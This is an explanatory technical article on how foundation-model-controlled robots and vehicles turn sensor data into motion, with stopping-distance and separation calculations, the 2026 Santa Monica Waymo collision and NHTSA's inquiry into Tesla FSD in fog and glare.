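# Perception errors and collisions in robots and vehicles controlled by foundation models

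## How a foundation model turns sensor data into motion

Foundation models, which are large neural networks pre-trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, control a growing number of robots and road vehicles. These machines compute a plan or motor commands from camera images, often combined with other sensor readings and an instruction in words. A perception error occurs when the software's representation of the scene does not match the actual scene. For example, the representation might omit a person or place a pole two metres from its true position. A machine that acts on such an error can hit someone or something.

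Robot makers long used separate programs for perception, planning and control. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how learned models took over more of that chain. SayCan, an early system, used a large language model as a robot's high-level planner. RT-2's developers went further by training one network on web data and robot demonstrations together. They treated robot actions as tokens, the word-like units in which a language model produces text.

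A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text, so it needs other software to turn its output into movement. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and produces motor commands. Engineers call any learned function that chooses a machine's next action from its sensor data a policy, so a VLA is a policy by itself.

Suppose a robot's camera records a person's hand beside a mug on a table. The software receives this frame as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The system's design determines how it turns those numbers into motor commands.

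### A planner that calls skills

In the design that descends from SayCan, a model plans and separate programs move the robot. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, a VLM released in July 2026, is a current example. Developers declare the robot's control functions to the model as "tools" and stream video into it (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). The model takes a video frame and an instruction, such as "fetch the mug", and outputs a call to one of those functions, perhaps "move the gripper to this point". The function's code works out the joint movements. As new frames arrive, the model uses them to estimate whether the step has finished and which call should come next. In Hansen and Xu's example, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot fetches a snack while the model calls Spot's existing functions for navigation and arm movement.

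The planner calls skills rather than computing motor commands, so when it misreads a scene, the result is a wrong call or a sensible call at the wrong moment. A skill may have its own safeguards, such as a navigation routine that stops for obstacles, but it cannot correct the goal. If the planner mistakes the hand for the mug and passes on the hand's position, a simple grasping routine will close the gripper there.

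The skills can themselves be learned. In the 2025 version of Google's system, the planner writes an instruction in ordinary language for each step, and a VLA carries it out (Google DeepMind, 2025).

### Vision-language-action models

A VLA uses learned networks for every step from frame to movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google's newest VLA as converting vision and language input into motor control for robots including full humanoids. Li and colleagues divide the usual VLA into three parts. A visual encoder cuts the frame into patches and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the patch's content. A language backbone, which is a large language model, combines these embeddings with the instruction and often with the current joint positions. An action decoder turns the result into commands.

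Decoders differ in speed. Some divide each command into fixed bins and generate the bins one after another, like words, so they take longer when the robot has more joints. Others add a small network that predicts the continuous values directly. A method called flow matching turns random noise into a movement in a few steps, which suits fast, dexterous work.

In the notation that Li and colleagues use, slightly simplified, the policy is

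π(aₜ | o₁ … oₜ, l)

where aₜ is the action at time t, o₁ … oₜ are the observations up to that time and l is the instruction. Developers mostly train it by behaviour cloning: they record people steering the robot through a task and adjust the network to minimise −Σ log π(aₜ | o₁ … oₜ, l), summed over the recorded steps. The loss falls as the network gives a higher probability to the action that the human demonstrator took. Nothing in the formula measures the distance to a bystander. Whatever caution the policy has about people must come from the demonstrations, from the earlier pre-training or from some further training stage.

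Many VLAs output an action chunk, a short sequence of motor commands that the robot executes before the next output arrives. Chunks make movement smoother, but the robot replans less often. If a chunk holds 25 commands and the robot executes 50 a second, the chunk lasts half a second. If a hand enters the robot's path just after the camera frame was taken, those commands don't change, and the robot travels farther before it can begin to stop.

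*Introducing Helix 02*, published by the humanoid maker Figure, describes a VLA with three layers. The slow top layer interprets the scene and the instruction, and sends embeddings to the middle layer. The middle layer also reads the head cameras, palm cameras, fingertip touch sensors and joint positions, and it outputs target positions for every joint 200 times a second. The bottom layer, which has 10 million parameters, turns those targets into actuator commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. Figure says this bottom layer replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

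Figure's later model, Helix 2.5, fits the definitions a little less well. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Helix 02 started from a pre-trained VLM, whereas Figure trained Helix 2.5 from random initial weights on its own dataset of human behaviour. Helix 2.5 is still a foundation model in the broad sense, but it no longer builds on a model trained on web text and images.

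### The hybrid: Waymo's Foundation Model

A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in a second, and a large VLM's response time can be unpredictable. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, therefore runs a fast perception network alongside a slower VLM. The description below is Waymo's own, mainly from *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, and the company has a commercial interest in promoting its design over those its rivals favour.

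Let the frame now show a street, with a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van. It goes to two networks:

- The sensor fusion encoder combines the cameras with radar and with lidar, which measures distance by laser light. It puts out a set of objects together with embeddings. The pedestrian should appear here as an object with a position.
- The driving VLM works on camera data. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and fine-tuned it on driving. Its use lies in rare scenes that call for general knowledge. Waymo's example is a vehicle on fire ahead: the lane beside it may be physically clear, and the VLM can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route.

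A third network, the world decoder, takes the output of the other two. It predicts how other road users will move and generates a trajectory, the car's planned path for the next few moments. A slide by Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, also shows text prompts and the vehicle's history as inputs, and text "rationales" as another output of the VLM.

Waymo explains the split in a later post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, which says that VLMs are "too slow for real-time control" and lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own. An outside analysis, Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, adds that these models produce their answers token by token, locate objects imprecisely, and sometimes overlook an object or report one that is not there. The analysis draws on Waymo's papers and an interview with Waymo's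 co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov. Waymo had earlier built EMMA, a research model that mapped camera data to driving plans in a single Gemini-based network. Waymo's researchers listed poor spatial reasoning and the amount of computation it required among the obstacles to using it on the road.

The full-size networks are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the large "teacher" models do, a procedure known as distillation. A student model then drives the car. Waymo's post says that distillation retains the superior performance of the large models but gives no figures for how much performance the student loses, so a teacher's test results may not hold for the student.

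Before the car follows a trajectory, a separate onboard layer checks it. Waymo describes this layer as an AI-based system that compares each proposed path with hard physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. How much this protects against a perception error depends on where the layer gets its information about the street. Waymo says that the model's structured outputs, such as objects and road elements, make safety validation possible while driving, and that the world decoder also produces signals for validating trajectories. If the layer and the planner rely on the same set of objects, neither will account for a pedestrian missing from that set. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition defeats both a system and its backup. Waymo doesn't specify in either of its posts whether the layer receives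 sensor data independently.

Tesla and the British company Wayve promote a single network that handles the whole driving task. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, quoted in Understanding AI, concedes that the older modular software was much easier to debug, but says that writing human values into code proved very hard. Waymo replies that it is hard to see how a network that goes from pixels to steering reaches its decisions. Understanding AI considers the contrast exaggerated. Waymo trains its three networks together, passing error signals back through all of them, and Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". But Waymo's engineers can check for a perception error by looking for the pedestrian in the encoder's object output for that moment. They would have no equally direct test for a network without such an intermediate output.

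### Where an error can enter

Between the scene and the movement there are five places where things can go wrong:

- Sensor: heavy rain hides a pedestrian from the camera before any software has run.
- Recognition: the pedestrian is plain in the image, and the model does not report her.
- Memory over time: a child walks behind a van, and the software drops him from its record of the street.
- Decision: the software identifies a burning car correctly and plans a path close beside it.
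- Timing of execution: a robot pouring coffee registers the full cup and stops a second late.

Extra sensors help most with the first of these. According to Waymo, lidar provides precise geometry, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog or dust that blocks a camera's view. Recognition is harder to fix with hardware. A miss, or false negative, is a hazard that is present but that the system does not report. A VLM can also give a correct answer only because its training data made that answer likely, regardless of what the image showed. Grounding is the degree to which a model's answer depends on the sensor data, and a poorly grounded model may do well until it encounters an unusual object in the road.

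Google's tests of Gemini Robotics ER 2 give some idea of how well robots handle memory and timing. In one test, reported by Hansen and Xu, the model had to sort video frames into five bands of task progress, from just begun to nearly finished. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing if the bands were equally common. In another, it had to find the frame in which a key event happened, and it was off by an average of 0.96 seconds. That error is small enough for many household chores but large for a gripper closing near someone's fingers. Both measurements are Google's own, and neither counts collisions.

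In a VLA without added checks, an error from any earlier stage passes directly into the robot's movement. In the example of the table with the mug, the encoder might give the hand nearly the same embedding as a folded cloth. The decoder would then produce the kind of motion that demonstrators made around cloths, which may be a quick reach through the place where the hand is. The model produces no list of objects that another program could compare with the planned motion, and the motor controllers execute a wrong command as accurately as a right one. In Helix 02, the bottom layer receives joint positions and body motion but no camera images. It can keep the robot on its feet, but it has no input that would reveal a hand in the way. The fingertip touch sensors send data to the layer above, and only once contact has occurred.

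Li and colleagues point out that errors can also compound over a long sequence of actions. A slightly wrong movement leaves the arm in a position that few demonstrations contain, so the next frame resembles the training data less than the last one did, and the next command is less reliable.

Developers can interrupt this path with a safety filter or a runtime monitor. A safety filter is software between the policy and the motors that changes or blocks commands that break a stated limit. A runtime monitor tracks the system as it runs and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. Google assigns part of this work to the planner. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person came near and resumed once the area was clear, but the halt again depends on a VLM recognizing the person. In the model card for ER 2, Google DeepMind (2026) tells users not to use its robotics models for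 safety-critical applications.

### Driver assistance, driverless systems and operating domains

When the software misses something on the road, the consequences depend heavily on who is responsible for catching the error. With driver assistance, which the industry often calls L2 after a standard scale of automation, a human must supervise the software and take over when necessary. In a driverless system, often called L4, no human in the vehicle is responsible for driving. An attentive supervising driver may brake for a pedestrian the software has missed. A driverless car that cannot continue has to reach a safe state by itself, such as being stopped at the kerb.

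Every driverless service also has an operating domain, which the standards call an "operational design domain": the roads, places, speeds, weather and times for which its maker has approved it. The word "driverless" means little unless that domain is specified. For example, UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, relaying the trade site Electrek in October 2026, describes robotaxi zones in six metropolitan areas that cover only parts of each city, with mostly low-speed routes that largely avoid highways. A clean record in those zones would be little evidence of how safely the cars drive on highways.

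These services depend on permission as well as technical capability, so a gap in a service map doesn't prove a technical limit. Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area carry a safety driver because California requires one. Waymo's passengers could not ride to or from Los Angeles International Airport in November 2026, when the company was still in talks with airport officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

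Waymo and Tesla disagree about whether a driver-assistance system can be developed into a driverless one. Waymo calls improving an L2 system until it drives alone "a false summit", arguing that only a car with full responsibility encounters the situations that human supervisors resolve without noticing. Tesla is trying a version of that approach. Its customers' cars run Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system, and the company said in October that it might let owners in the United States use them without supervision inside its robotaxi zones from the second quarter of 2027.

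### What is in service in late 2026

Driverless taxis are the only use of these designs to reach the public at scale. Waymo's *From the road* (14 October 2026) announced that fully autonomous rides were open to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, and by November the Los Angeles Times counted 15 US cities with Waymo service. Earlier in the year, the company reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which cites TechCrunch.

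On 2 December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous robotaxi miles. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that Tesla did not make clear whether this total includes supervised miles. Two months earlier, the company had put its unsupervised total at nearly 2 million. If all 10 million miles were unsupervised, each of the just over 1,300 vehicles listed by a crowd-sourced tracker would have had to drive about 100 miles a day since then. A busy taxi can do that, so the total may or may not include supervised miles. The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, was carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas and was due to start in Miami on 12 December.

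Robots are further behind. The world had five million industrial robots in 2025, but Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* warns that this is not the number of humanoids or of machines with the latest AI models. The article also describes one of the longer factory trials, in which Figure's earlier robot, Figure 02, moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at BMW's plant in South Carolina, in about 1,250 operating hours over ten months in 2025. BMW's account mentions additional safety barriers and partitions, so although the trial is evidence that the robot could do the job, it is much weaker evidence of how the robot would behave with people within reach.

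Google offers its planner, ER 2, to any developer, but Parada says that only early-access partners get the VLAs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* lists the on-device version, which runs on the robot itself without a network connection, as available to "trusted testers". The On-Device model card (Google DeepMind, 2026) lists two limitations: tasks unlike those in the model's training data, and robots with many joints.

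Robots controlled by foundation models are still at the trial stage in homes. Figure's video of Helix 02 unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes without human help is a company demonstration. Its September test of Helix 2.5 is more informative because the company set the rules beforehand. The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes from which Figure had collected no data. Infobae reports that a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task without any human intervention for safety. The robot succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for an otherwise identical policy that was not pre-trained on human behaviour. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* adds that these are company figures without independent peer review, and that the robot is not on sale. The published rate also counts both a badly folded towel and a safety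 intervention as failures, so it does not show how often the robot was dangerous.

The NEO, a soft-bodied home humanoid from 1X, is on sale, with US deliveries due to start in 2026. It has basic autonomy, and for chores it cannot yet do, an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls it remotely after the owner books a session and grants access, as SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* explains. In an early press trial, a person controlled every movement, and the robot still took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Either the model or the operator could cause an incident with such a robot, so an investigator would first have to find out which was in control.

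Warehouses may come next. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to bring in up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

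## Working out how much delay and error a situation allows

A perception error leads to a collision only if the machine runs out of time or space before it corrects itself. A robotaxi that detects a pedestrian half a second late on a wide, empty avenue brakes a little harder than usual, but with the same delay beside a row of stopped cars, it may hit her. Anyone deploying such a machine therefore begins by listing the events that could injure someone, then calculates how much delay and error each one allows.

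The entries have to be specific enough for an engineer to calculate with. "A child runs out between stopped cars while the robotaxi passes at 25 mph" gives a speed and suggests how late the child comes into view, while "the car hits a pedestrian" does neither. For the robot at the table with the mug, an entry might be "a person reaches for the mug while the arm moves towards it at 1 m/s".

### Broken parts and inadequate systems

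Two standards for road vehicles cover different causes of such events. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a camera that goes dark, a memory chip that corrupts a number, or code that departs from its specification. For each harmful event, engineers rate how severe the injury would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event could happen, and how well the people involved could still avoid it. Together, the ratings determine an integrity level. The levels with special requirements run from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development and testing. In a driverless car, the rating for avoidance is usually poor because nobody inside can brake.

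ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise when nothing in a system has broken but the system is still not good enough for the scene. For example, a perception network might miss a child carrying a large cardboard box even though the chips and code are working as designed. The standard calls the circumstance that exposes the weakness, here the box, a triggering condition. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce the known hazards by improving the design or narrowing the operating domain, and they look for unknown ones through analysis and testing.

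Most of a foundation model's perception errors fall under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that can arise even when no component has failed. This affects the choice of protection. A second camera helps when the first one fails, but a second copy of the same network will probably miss a child that the first copy missed.

### Stopping distance for a vehicle

Between the moment a hazard comes into view and the moment a car stands still, the car travels through two stages. During the reaction time t, which lasts until the brakes take hold, it continues at its original speed v and covers a distance of v·t. Then it slows down. If the deceleration a is constant, stopping takes v/a seconds, and the average speed over that period is v/2, so the car covers another v²/2a. The total is

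d = v·t + v²/2a

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) with a reaction time of 0.5 s covers 6.9 m before it starts braking. Firm braking at 7 m/s² on a dry road takes another 13.8 m, for a total of 20.7 m. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the total is 31 m. Halving the speed on the dry road cuts the total to 6.9 m, a third of the original distance, because braking distance depends on the square of the speed.

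Delays and errors in perception both reduce the distance available to the car. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 m during every tenth of a second of delay. If the software places a pedestrian two metres farther away than she is, the car has two metres less than it planned for. If the software misses her, the effect is like a delay that grows until the system reports her or the car reaches her.

An engineer can also solve the equation for speed:

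v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − a·t

If a parked van hides the pavement until the car is 7 m away, and the other values are the same as on the dry road, the car can stop in time only from about 25 km/h or less. Better recognition cannot raise that limit much, because the person is hidden from the camera until the car is that close. The planner has to choose a suitable speed while the road still looks clear.

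### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The fullest official account so far is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US government's independent accident investigator.

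The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was driving north, empty, at 17 mph. The weather was clear and the road was dry. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries.

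According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. The NTSB confirms the initial speed and the braking, but its preliminary report does not give the moment of detection or the speed at impact.

The stopping formula shows how narrow the margin was. These calculations are only illustrative, because neither account states the actual braking rate, and they assume a constant 7 m/s². Braking from 17 mph (7.6 m/s) to 6 mph (2.7 m/s) would have taken 0.7 s and 3.6 m. The car needed about 0.5 m more to stop completely. It covered that distance in 0.07 s at its original speed, so braking 0.07 s earlier would have stopped it just short of her. The extra distance needed would be 0.7 m at a braking rate of 5 m/s² and 0.4 m at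 9 m/s².

A slightly lower speed would have had the same effect. If a car under constant braking slows from 17 to 6 mph, it could have stopped in the same distance from √(17² − 6²), or 15.9 mph, whatever the braking rate. The crash happened in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) beyond the end of a 15-mph one. A car travelling at 15 mph and braking from the same point would have stopped in time. Even without stopping, it might have missed the girl, because she was crossing from the car's left and had already passed most of its width when its right-hand side struck her.

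Speed is also the subject of the regulator's inquiry. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The evaluation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. The agency wants to establish whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. It describes other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles at the scene, all of which might have prompted a careful driver to slow down before any child stepped out. NHTSA also describes the SUV as double-parked, but the NTSB's later account, based on video, places it in the queue for the stop sign.

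Waymo defends the car's performance by saying that its peer-reviewed model shows a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. A collision at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, because impact energy rises with the square of speed. If the car and the human both brake at 7 m/s², Waymo's claim implies that the car began braking about 0.3 s before the modelled human would have. That is plausible for a computer that was already tracking the street, but Waymo's post does not include the inputs to its calculation.

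But the comparison starts with the human driver already at that spot and apparently travelling at 17 mph. It tests who reacts better once the girl is visible, not whether an attentive driver would have approached the queue more slowly. Billy Riggs, an autonomous-vehicle researcher at the University of San Francisco, however, says in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars obey school-zone limits many people ignore, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl far more. The arithmetic supports his second point, since a car doing the permitted 25 mph and braking over the same 3.6 m would have hit her at about 19 mph.

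Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) paraphrases Waymo as saying that the vehicle performed exactly as planned. If so, ISO 26262 has little bearing on the case, because nothing malfunctioned. ISO 21448 covers questions such as whether the plan was good enough for that street at that hour. By Waymo's account, the car detected the child promptly and braked hard before the collision, so it would have scored well on a test that measured only how quickly it recognises pedestrians. None of the official documents links the collision to a particular model in the car's software.

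Both federal investigations appear to be unfinished. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause and says that all aspects of the crash remain under investigation. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story of 9 November, mentions NHTSA's evaluation without reporting an outcome. NHTSA asked Waymo how it maps school zones and determines their speed limits, how its cars detect and classify children and groups of children, and what decisions led to the collision. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the spaces for answers to these questions are blank.

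### Protective separation for a robot

The child's movement hardly affects the car's stopping distance, because she runs across its path. But a person near a robot may walk straight towards it and keep walking while it stops, so the robot needs a larger margin than its own stopping distance.

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share space with workers, contains a formula for that margin. It allows some robots to touch people within force limits, but a robot that must stop before contact has to keep a protective separation distance. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) applies the formula to a factory robot with learned control. With the robot's own movement put first, the formula is

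S = v_r·t_r + b + v_h(t_r + t_s) + C + z_r + z_s

The terms have these meanings:

- v_r·t_r is the distance the robot covers at its original speed v_r during its reaction time t_r, until its brakes take hold.
- b is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- v_h(t_r + t_s) is the distance the person covers, at speed v_h, during that reaction time and the time t_s that the robot then takes to brake to a standstill.
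- C is the intrusion distance, which allows for a part of the body, such as a hand, getting past the sensor's detection boundary before the sensor responds.
- z_r and z_s allow for errors in the measured positions of the robot and the person.

The z terms are the only ones that represent inaccurate perception, and they are usually small. An allowance of two centimetres covers a hand that the software places two centimetres from its true position, but not a hand that it mistakes for a cloth. To cover a missed detection, an engineer has to include in t_r the time until the system detects the person. If it never does, no finite distance is enough.

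*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots. It reports that the separation formulas have moved from the technical specification into Annex L of the new edition, under the requirements of section 5.14.5. The annex is normative, so a company that claims conformity and uses this method has to follow it.

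The delay and error a situation allows depend heavily on how fast the person is assumed to move. ISO 13855, a standard for positioning safety sensors such as light curtains, uses 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains. Researchers sometimes choose lower values. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 m/s for a person working beside a UR5, a common industrial arm, because the workspace is small. The arm moves at up to 0.3 m/s, reacts in 0.08 s and stops in another 0.15 s. With that paper's allowances of 0.08 m for intrusion and 0.04 m for position errors, and assuming uniform braking, the required separation is about 0.35 m. For a hand moving at 2.0 m/s, the same robot would need 0.63 m.

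Conditions also change after the robot enters service. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which the required separation grows from about 1.9 m to 2.86 m after the reaction time increases by 60 milliseconds, braking weakens to 1.2 m/s², and the allowance for sensing uncertainty rises by 10 cm. Weaker braking adds 0.70 m, because the person keeps walking while the robot takes longer to stop, and the slower reaction adds 0.156 m. At a measured distance of 2.0 m from the person, the robot initially had about 10 cm to spare but is now 86 cm too close. A worn brake, a heavier load or a busier processor could use up the margin without any change to the model.

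### What an action chunk adds

The increase of 0.156 m for 60 ms corresponds to a closing speed of 2.6 m/s, the combined speed of a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot moving at 1.0 m/s. At those speeds, an action chunk that the robot executes for 0.5 s without using new sensor data adds 1.3 m to the separation the robot needs, of which the person covers 0.8 m and the robot 0.5 m. This is the worst case, in which the person starts towards the robot just after the camera captures the frame on which the chunk is based.

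Inference time, the time the network needs to compute an output, adds to this delay. Suppose the robot computes its next chunk while it executes the current one. If a person appears just after one frame, the robot cannot respond until it has captured the next frame, one chunk length later, and computed a new chunk from it. Assuming inference takes 0.1 s, the total delay is 0.6 s, and the robot and the person move 1.56 m closer together before braking can begin. A robot that finishes each chunk before it captures a new frame takes even longer to respond, though it may stand still while it computes.

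The table shows the effect of longer chunks on the whole margin. It assumes the same two speeds, braking at 2.0 m/s², 0.2 m for all the allowances together, and 0.1 s for inference and every other delay. For the last column, the table uses a version of the formula solved for speed, which *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives as

v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T_r)² − 2a(C − S)) − a·T_r − v_h

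Here, a is the robot's deceleration, T_r is its reaction time, S is its current distance from the person, and C stands for the combined allowances.

| Time run without new sensing | Total reaction time | Separation needed at 1.0 m/s | Highest robot speed with a person 2.0 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 s | 1.5 m | 1.33 m/s |
| 0.25 s | 0.35 s | 2.2 m | 0.90 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 0.6 s | 2.8 m | 0.55 m/s |
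| 1.0 s | 1.1 s | 4.1 m | 0.02 m/s |

With a one-second chunk, the robot would practically have to stand still whenever someone walked towards it from two metres away. A developer can shorten the chunk, slow the robot down, keep people farther away, or connect a separate sensor to the brakes so that the robot's reaction time no longer depends on the policy.

The speeds developers publish for their models can understate how long a robot takes to react to a person. The middle layer of Figure's Helix 02 sends new joint targets every 5 ms, in which time a person and a robot closing at 2.6 m/s approach each other by only 1.3 cm. But that rate does not show how old the camera frame behind each command is, or how long the slower layer above takes to register that a person has entered the room. For a planner like Gemini Robotics ER 2, delay may matter less than how accurately it judges time. If it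 ordered a halt 0.96 s late, its average timing error in Google's video test, the gap would shrink by 2.5 m at the same closing speed, although that test did not measure stopping.

In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, a safety monitor uses the formula while the robot works. The monitor surrounds each link of the arm with an imaginary sphere of radius S and recalculates the radii every 0.1 s, so the spheres are larger when the arm moves faster. Stopping for people in this way increased production time by 11% compared with a run without interventions. A conventional method that adjusts speed according to distance increased it more.

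Checking only the present distance between robot and person would not be enough, because the smallest gap may occur later, while the robot is braking (*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, 2026). The paper's method predicts the distance over the whole manoeuvre and finds the minimum. It uses the same motion as the car's stopping formula, with constant speed during the reaction time and uniform braking afterwards.

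### Humanoids and homes

All these calculations require a reliable figure for the robot's stopping time, which is hard to obtain for a humanoid. An arm bolted to the floor can cut its motor power and apply its brakes, but a humanoid that loses power falls over, so it has to keep balancing while it stops. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, the time this takes depends on the balancing policy and the phase of the robot's stride. The paper therefore uses the longest measured stopping time and describes the resulting distance as a bounded worst case rather than a certified separation. The robot could take longer to stop in an untested situation.

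A walking humanoid can also approach the sensor boundary that protects people from it, so the study limits the robot's route and speed. According to the study, the sensors and the safety controller can be evaluated with established methods, but it does not claim a certified safety rating for the complete humanoid.

ISO 10218-2 does not apply in homes, because its scope excludes places to which "the public or non-working adults have access" (ISO, 2025). The maker of a household robot can use the same equations, but has to justify its own values for people the factory figures were not meant to cover, such as a toddler running across the kitchen or someone who trips and falls towards the robot.

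## What vehicles have misperceived on the road

The formulas for stopping distance and separation assume that the software recognizes a hazard and responds to it. Much of the public record of cases where this did not happen comes from road vehicles, because manufacturers in the United States must report safety defects and many crashes involving automated driving. Deployers can use that record to decide which failures to look for. The table lists four of them and the stage at which each occurred.

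| Failure to look for | Documented case | Stage that failed, as far as the record goes | Language model in the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras degrade and the driver gets no timely warning | Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust (investigation EA26002) | Sensing, then the software meant to notice the degradation | NHTSA's documents identify none |
| The car detects a hazard and drives into it | Waymo, flooded road, 20 April 2026 (recall 26E026) | Decision, or recognition of how serious the hazard was | Waymo's published design includes one; no known role |
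| The car obeys a command, then loses it | Waymo, police officer, 8 May 2026 (recall 26E087) | Probably memory | Waymo's published design includes one; no known role |
| The software keeps changing an object's class and loses its track | Uber test car, Tempe, 18 March 2018 | Recognition and memory, then decision | The accident report describes none |

The last column needs some care because nobody outside Waymo can tell which network handled the water or the police officer, or whether a VLM was running in those cars at all. Waymo describes a VLM working alongside its faster perception network, but its flood recall names the whole driving system as the affected component, and press accounts of the police-officer recall are no more specific.

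### Cameras that degrade without a timely warning

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone to follow the road and detect what is on it. The US regulator NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, the second and deeper stage of a defect investigation, with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), dated 18 March. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD. NHTSA lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the fatal crash, on 28 November 2023, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

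When Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection" system. This software is meant to detect when the cameras no longer provide a usable view and warn the driver early enough to take over. NHTSA counts glare, fog and airborne dust as degradation, but not conditions the car can deal with itself, such as ordinary rain, which it has wipers for, or darkness, which it has headlights for.

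In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, the agency breaks the task into intervals and asks the company to time each one:

- from the moment the fog or glare comes into view until the software recognises it
- from recognition until the software decides to keep driving or to hand over
- from first detection until the driver gets an alert
- from the alert until FSD disengages

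By the stopping formula, a driver at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) who takes two seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 111 m to stop, so the alert must come about four seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. The two-second response time is an assumption, and a driver who has stopped paying attention may need longer.

Fog makes this impossible if the software waits for an obstacle to appear. The contrast between a dark object and the fog behind it falls exponentially with distance:

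C(d) = C₀ · e^(−βd)

Here C₀ is the contrast at close range, d is the distance, and β depends on the density of the fog. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. If visibility is 100 m, β is about 0.03 per metre. A stopped lorry then keeps 47% of its contrast at 25 m and 22% at 50 m, but less than 4% at the 111 m that the driver needs. An alert comes too late if the software waits for the lorry to stand out in the image, so it has to warn about the fog itself. Fog can be hard to recognise because the nearby road may look clear and the distance only pale, much like an empty road under an overcast sky. NHTSA therefore asks in its letter how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight.

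False alarms are the other difficulty. If poor visibility affects one minute of driving in a thousand, a detector that catches 99% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1% of the clear ones will produce about ten false alarms for every true one. Drivers will learn to ignore it. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the thresholds and error counts of two detector updates, called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and for any trade-offs in changes meant to reduce needless braking. It has also asked why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

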